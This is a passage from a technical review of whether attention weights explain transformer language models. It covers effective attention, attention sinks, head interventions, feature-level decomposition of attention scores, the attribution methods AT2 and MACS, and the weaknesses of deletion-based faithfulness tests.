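The second condition keeps the weights' sum at 1. With 512 tokens and value vectors of 64 numbers, δ has 512 entries. The first condition imposes at most 64 independent equations and the second adds at most one more, so δ can still vary in at least 447 independent directions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output. With 64 tokens or fewer, the weights are unique if no value vector is a linear combination of the others.

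*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the head must be able to compute the alternative weights from its queries and keys. If the keys and values stay fixed, the head can change its weights at a position only through the query, which usually has 64 numbers, and it must reproduce an output of 64 numbers. That gives as many equations as unknowns, so one would normally expect isolated alternatives at most, not a continuous range. A retrained head with different keys would have more freedom.

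Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call the remainder effective attention. Of all the lists of weights that give the same output, it has the smallest sum of squares. For both sets of weights in the table, effective attention is 0.167 for A and B, 0.333 for C and 0 for D. This solution is unique, but its values add up to 0.667 rather than 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that such values are no longer a probability distribution and proposes a different projection that keeps them one.

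Effective attention also gives C twice the score of A, although A had the larger weight in both versions. It shows only what can be inferred about the weights from the output, which may differ from how the head divided its attention. It is most clearly useful for finding weight that has no effect on the output, such as most of BERT's attention to the separator.

### Large weights on tokens that add little

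An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's weight but contributes little content. BERT's separator token is one example. In models that generate text from left to right, the first token is often a sink.

One explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. A head that attends to the subject of a verb, for example, will sometimes be at a position with no such subject. It can still add little to the output by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero. Clark and colleagues had suggested that BERT's heads use the separator in this way, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this explanation.

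It also makes sense that the token is always available. BERT's separator appears in every input. In a left-to-right model, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, because the mask hides later tokens. Availability alone doesn't explain why the token's value vector is short, so it complements the first explanation.

A sink can affect the output even if its contribution is zero, because it draws weight away from other tokens, as "the" did in the translation example. If a sink gets a weight of 0.9 and a word with a value of 5 gets 0.1, the output is 0.5, when it would have been 5 without the sink. A map of contributions would miss this effect. Rollout incorrectly treats the 0.9 as information passed on from the sink, and carries that error through all the layers above.

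Kobayashi and colleagues suggested designing attention so that a head can collect almost nothing without such a token. One way is to add 1 to the total by which softmax divides. With three tokens that each score −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.333. With the extra 1, each gets 0.043, and the weights sum to 0.13. If the scores are all 3, the weights sum to 0.98, so the head can still pass on almost a full average when scores are high.

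Another way to let a head add nothing is to multiply its output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. This removes the need for a sink, but the attention map doesn't show the gate's value. When the gate is near 0, even a token with a high attention weight contributes little through that head.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares attention with other explanation methods mathematically. It uses a transformer simple enough to derive formulas for each method. The model has one attention layer with several heads, no residual connections and no feed-forward network. A linear layer turns the heads' outputs into a score, and the model labels a review positive if the score is above zero.

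Only the classification token's query matters in this model, and that query is the same for every review. Each value vector depends on one word and its position. The word "not" therefore can't change the value vector of "good" or its score against the query, so the model has none of the mixing between words that makes deeper attention maps hard to read. Attention weights should have a better chance of working as explanations here than in a deeper transformer.

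For a single head, let α be a token's attention weight and s the amount by which its value would push the score if it had all the weight. The methods then give:

| Method | Score for a token |
|---|---|
| Attention | α |
| Gradient | α × (effect of changing the token's value + effect of changing its weight) |
| LIME | about 1.5 × (αs − the same product for an "unknown" token in its place) |

When a model has several heads, the gradient and LIME formulas average over them. To make an attention map, a user has to choose between the average and the largest weight across heads, and the two can give quite different maps.

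The effect of changing a token's weight depends on how much its value differs from the weighted average of all the values. If the difference is negligible, the gradient is α multiplied by the same vector for every token. In a one-head model, the length of the gradient then ranks tokens exactly as attention does, whatever the tokens are. Some agreement between attention and gradients therefore follows from the arithmetic, as in Jain and Wallace's classifier without an LSTM.

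LIME alters the text here by replacing random words with the "unknown" token. If that token contributes nothing, LIME's score is 1.5 times the word's contribution αs. LIME would therefore rank the item with a contribution of −0.30 ahead of the one with 0.09, and correctly give it a negative score. But the score depends on the replacement, so a word that contributes exactly as much as the "unknown" token gets a score near zero, even if both strongly affect the output.

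In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, the classifier's input was "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The word "popular" ranked first by attention, whether they averaged the weights over the heads or took the largest. All the other methods ranked a different word first. Only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that "questionable" counted against a positive label.

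The gradient formula is exact for this model, but the LIME formula is an approximation that needs more assumptions. It assumes that all the words are different and that the text is long but much shorter than the model's maximum length. It also assumes that the attention scores stay within fixed limits as the maximum length grows, which forces every weight towards zero. A sink that keeps half of a head's attention in texts of any length would violate this last assumption. In practice, Lopardo and colleagues found that the approximation matched LIME well on film reviews with repeated words, including one of only 99 tokens.

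They concluded that gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights because both account for the layer after attention. The formulas support this for the one-layer model, but don't show that LIME is faithful in a deep transformer, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer and a word's effect can depend on its neighbours.

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers, each with six heads, which labelled 82% of film reviews correctly. For one negative review, they compared LIME's scores with the average attention in the first layer and found a correlation of −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. They took this to suggest a significant relationship in deeper models too. But the correlations come from a single review and from the first layer, the only one in which each position still holds just its own word.

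## What do interventions on attention show in current language models?

Changing where a few chosen heads attend can change a language model's answer predictably, but shifting attention in every head at once has had little consistent effect. A heatmap of attention weights can't show these effects because it records only the weights the model computed. A head may attend strongly to a word without affecting the output, because later layers don't use what it copies or because a second head supplies the same information. Testing whether the output depends on a head's attention requires changing that attention and running the rest of the model again.

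### Three interventions

The simplest intervention removes a head by setting its output to zero. Zero may be an unusual value for that head, so some researchers instead replace the output with its average over many texts. If the model then does worse, it needed something specific that the head supplied.

A finer intervention blocks attention from one token to another by setting the score for that pair to minus infinity, as the transformer decoder's mask does for later words. Softmax then divides the freed weight among the other tokens. If the pair is blocked in only one head, information can still pass between the two tokens through other heads, layers and tokens. To prevent this, the intervention must block all later tokens from attending to the earlier one, in every head and layer, while the model reads the prompt. If the block starts only when the model begins to answer, the vectors of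 other words may already contain information from the blocked one.

Researchers can also use activation patching, which replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked if bananas are yellow and "no" when asked if they are red. A researcher records one head's output for the second question and inserts it while the model processes the first. If the answer changes to "no", that output contains information that distinguishes the two questions. The head produces the inserted values on a real input, but the rest of the model may never have processed them in this combination.

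Early studies mostly removed attention heads. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time in 2019 and found that most contributed little. That year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch and trained the model to leave fewer heads on. Both groups found that a model could lose most of its heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

If intervening on an attention head has little effect, that doesn't prove the head was unused, because heads can be redundant, just as words can. Kadem and Zheng point out that testing one component at a time assumes that components work independently, which is often false in neural networks.

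### An induction head at work

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave causal evidence about the role of these heads in small models made only of attention layers, but its evidence for larger models was correlational.

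Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined how induction works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model of unpublished size. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continued with "Sally". The attention heatmap shows attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues didn't consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" and not to another word.

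To answer that, they broke the attention scores into parts. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of features. A person can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Since a score multiplies a query by a key, it is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. The largest terms revealed the following process:

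1. At "Sally", some heads attend to the "Aunt" before it, because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title before a name" feature in the key. They copy information about "Aunt", so the vector at "Sally" now marks the word as the name of an aunt or uncle.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads have queries that match names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. They attend to "Sally".
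3. These heads copy "Sally" to the final position, which makes it the likeliest next word.

Suppose the text also mentioned a boy called Tom. With invented numbers, and ignoring all the other words, the second step might look like this:

| Name | Match for any name | Match for an aunt or uncle | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Tom | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 |

Without the aunt-or-uncle match, both names score 2 and each gets a weight of 0.5. Kamath and colleagues made this kind of change in the real model by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in a chosen set of heads. They left the content that those heads would copy unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Since they had altered only the attention scores, the new answer must have come from the change in attention.

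In this case, attention does explain a behaviour, but the explanation required more than the weight. It also required the reason for the weight, the content that the heads copied, and an intervention that changed the output as predicted.

The intervention had to cover about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, later heads compensate by attending to it. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. Such compensation would also make single heads look less important in removal tests than they normally are.

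### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues found an unexpected mechanism with the same method. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated one.

Two groups of attention heads check whether a colour matches a fruit, such as yellow and "banana". "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't match. Each group copies different information to the position of the colour, which later layers turn into "Yes" or "No". When Kamath and colleagues replaced a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer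 changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

Averaging attention over heads could hide this mechanism completely. The average might show the same link from the colour to "banana" for both questions, although the link comes from different heads and leads to opposite answers.

Heads can also attend to a word for reasons that have nothing to do with the word itself. In May 2026, Luger, Kamath and colleagues described in *HeadVis* how, in the same model, one head often attends from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country when one of them didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

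In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The original heatmap would have shown only a strong and apparently senseless link from "Ivory" to "a".

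The reasons for one attention weight don't necessarily describe what the head does in general. Another head in the same model had three unrelated behaviours: linking the two tokens of a year such as 1776, linking the pieces of long words, and linking line breaks. The feature pairs suggested that the first behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but testing each year showed that the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

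A further limit is that the method explains a score, but a weight also depends on the scores of the competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head doesn't attend to other tokens. Part of each vector remains unexplained. In a multiple-choice question, they found that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model computed that feature.

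Researchers outside Anthropic are working on the same problem. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for small sets of features that one part of a model writes into a token and that cause a later head to attend to that token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into features and measures how much of each score those features leave unexplained.

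### Shifting attention in all heads at once

Dangal and Shakya tried a much blunter intervention in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026). They tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay information from earlier in a text. If so, more attention to these function tokens might help a model use distant words.

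One intervention added a fixed amount, up to 2, to the attention score of every function token in every head and layer before softmax. At the largest setting, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. In OPT-1.3B, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. These percentages are relative to the original attention to those tokens, not to all the attention in the model.

| Model | Parameters | Reported effect |
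|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | no significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | better at 10–30 tokens, slightly worse at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | worse, by up to 5 percentage points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it. They acknowledge that they checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens and that the LLaMA results come from two random seeds.

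The outcome measure is a more serious problem. The effects are in percentage points of "degradation", which the methods section defines only as the fall in average attention with distance. If this experiment used that definition, it tested how attention responded to the shift but not whether the model's predictions changed.

Another of their experiments did measure behaviour. The models read four facts about people with invented names and then had to complete one of them. Dangal and Shakya counted how often the right name ranked above the other three, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. They write that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval across models, but their own figures suggest that it might:

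| Model | Fall in average attention, from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Among the three models, the less attention fell, the better retrieval was. The models also differ in size, training and design, so this comparison neither establishes nor refutes a link between attention and retrieval. Better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's view comes from within OPT-1.3B, where retrieval success rose from 36% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84% at 80 tokens while average attention fell. Even this is uncertain, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

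They also inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. They infer that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

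The small effects of the uniform shift are consistent with Anthropic's results. Concordance and discordance heads push the answer in opposite directions, so raising attention to "banana" in both groups could leave the answer unchanged. A shift across all heads combines many such effects.

More selective changes to attention can be useful even when we don't fully understand what the heads do. In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) found that language models' written explanations of their decisions often failed to reflect the evidence behind them. They used an attribution method to find the tokens that had mattered to a decision, then used those results to adjust attention while the model wrote its explanation. This made the explanations significantly more faithful in several models.

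### Learning which heads to trust

People often want to know only which parts of a prompt mattered, not how the model used them. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) count a passage as influential if removing it makes the model's response less probable. They then ask whether one can predict this effect from attention weights, without removing the passage.

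A simple average over heads is often a poor predictor, because heads differ in what they do. Take a question about the length of a field goal, where "21" is the relevant number in the text and "Chargers" is the name of a team. With invented weights:

| Word | Head A | Head B | Average | 1 × A + 0.1 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Chargers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

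The average ranks "Chargers" first, and the combination that mostly relies on head A ranks "21" first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns one such multiplier for every head:

1. Take 2,000 prompts and responses. For each, block attention to a random half or so of the tokens, and record the probability of the original response. Repeat this 32 times.
2. Adjust the multipliers until the weighted attention predicts these probabilities as well as possible.
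3. For a new response, read the attention weights and apply the same multipliers.

Removing a random half of the input handles redundancy better than removing one item at a time. If two sentences each contain the answer and half the sentences are removed at random, each is the only remaining source of the answer in a quarter of the trials. A model fitted to these trials therefore credits both sentences.

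Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, on Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), and on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removal better than average attention or gradients did. It did about as well as a method that fits a new model to dozens of removals for every response. Average attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini, even though AT2 used the same attention weights.

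Learning AT2's multipliers takes 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a response takes less than half the time of one ordinary run, while the removal method needs at least 32 runs per response. AT2 therefore takes less computation overall after explaining roughly 2,000 responses from the same model.

These results are good evidence that attention weights contain information about which tokens mattered. They don't show that ordinary heatmaps are reliable, because AT2 needs interventions to learn which heads to rely on. The comparison with gradients is also somewhat biased towards AT2, which was trained on the same kind of removal that the test used.

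### Looking for consistent attention

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), which needs no training. To score a token, MACS takes the largest weight that any head in a layer gives it, multiplies that weight by 0.8 and adds 0.2, then multiplies the results across all layers. The 0.2 keeps a token's score from falling to zero when one layer gives it no attention.

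The multiplication gives higher scores to tokens that receive steady attention across layers. In a model with three layers, a token whose largest weight is 0.6 in every layer scores 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.31. A token with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1 has the same average but scores 1 × 0.76 × 0.28 = 0.21.

Lan and colleagues compared MACS with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 350 questions about short texts. AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation, and AtMan suppresses attention to tokens and measures how the output changes.

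| Method | Finding the answer in the text | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

The removal test blocked attention to tokens in order of importance, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. The score is the difference between the two runs in how closely the new output resembled the original, so higher is better. MACS and AttnLRP scored the same within the margin of error of about 0.02, and both scored far higher than rollout. MACS slowed the model from 7.5 tokens per second to 5.7, while AttnLRP slowed it to 3.5.

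The first column is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it compares the highlighted words with answers that people had marked. Lan and colleagues also took the best result from all the steps of each response, and someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which step that is.

MACS ignores value vectors, so it should overrate attention sinks, which get large weights in many layers. The tests left special tokens out of the ranking, which probably excluded the most important sink. Still, a rule based only on attention matched a much more elaborate method on a removal test. When Lan and colleagues replaced the strongest head in each layer with the average over heads, the score for finding the answer fell from 0.601 to 0.570. Averaging over heads seems to cause part of the weakness of rollout and average attention, as with AT2.

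### Weaknesses of deletion tests

Most of this evidence depends on removing parts of the input. The usual tests, which Hu and colleagues applied to SEAT, are comprehensiveness, which runs the model without the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, which runs it with only those words. Both can give misleading results because of how they remove words, how many they keep, or the lack of a comparison with chance.

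In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) studied the first and last of these problems in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens ranked highest by attention or gradients and measured how much of the original prediction remained. In one of their examples, a model gives a film review a 78% chance of being positive and an empty text a 50% chance. If the model gives 72% when it sees only the kept words, those words preserve (72 − 50) / (78 − 50), or 79%, of the effect.

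That figure means little without knowing how well other words would do. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should get about 50%. They ran the test in two ways, either deleting the other words or replacing them with text from other examples. These are win rates for attention:

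| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, inference between sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference between sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2, film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

Attention in Llama-3.2 identifies important words for inference between sentences when the test deletes words, but does worse than chance when the test replaces them. The model, the task and the highlighted words are the same in both tests. Neither result is clearly right. Deletion can leave a few isolated words, which are unlike normal text, but replacement text may contain evidence of its own, such as a word of praise in a hostile review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both tests and trusting an explanation more when the results agree.

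In the deletion tests, explanations had a win rate below 50% against random words in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, though some of these rates were close enough to 50% that the shortfall may be chance. Of the 18, 14 used gradients and 4 used attention. Attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 direct comparisons with gradients. This result differs from Serrano and Smith's, in which ranking by gradients usually changed the decision with fewer erasures, and it is a reason not to treat gradients as the standard that attention has to meet.

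The win rates also barely correlated with how well the highlighted words matched the words people had marked as reasons. Basu and Chakraborty checked this for three models on one dataset, so the result may not generalize, but it supports the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined the number of words kept. Some newer tests keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its importance score. In a ten-word text, a method whose scores average 0.3 keeps three words on average, and one whose scores average 0.8 keeps eight. The second method may do better on sufficiency simply because the model receives more of the text.

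Huang and Chan correct the tests by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, average 0.7. The ranking of the words doesn't change. They applied the corrected tests mainly to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their own method, which combines attention, value vectors and gradients, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

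The experiments also separated two effects that a single deletion test mixes together. If the model recomputes its attention after words are deleted, the change in output includes the effect of attending to other words instead. If the original attention stays fixed, the change comes mainly from losing the content of the deleted words. Deleting a word that draws attention away from useful words may therefore affect the output in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

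### How far the results reach

None of these experiments used the strongest language models of late 2026. Most used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, though Huang and Chan also tested Llama-3.1-70B. Anthropic's studies in 2025 and 2026 used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was one of the company's smaller models even in 2024. Outsiders can't repeat such work on the leading closed models because they have no access to the attention weights.

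In transformers of any size that compute attention scores from queries and keys, a score splits into feature pairs in the same way, and redundant heads can hide each other's importance. But the measured figures depend on the model. AT2's multipliers must be trained separately for each model, and Basu and Chakraborty's win rates varied widely even among seven small models.

Current models also process much longer texts than most of these tests used. The texts in the MACS comparison averaged 169 tokens, and Luger and colleagues note that heads which often attend over long distances have been studied less. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, select 2,048 tokens before attending. If researchers blocked one of those tokens before the selection, another would take its place, and the measured effect would combine the loss of one token with the gain of another. Researchers would have to hold the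 selection fixed to separate the two.
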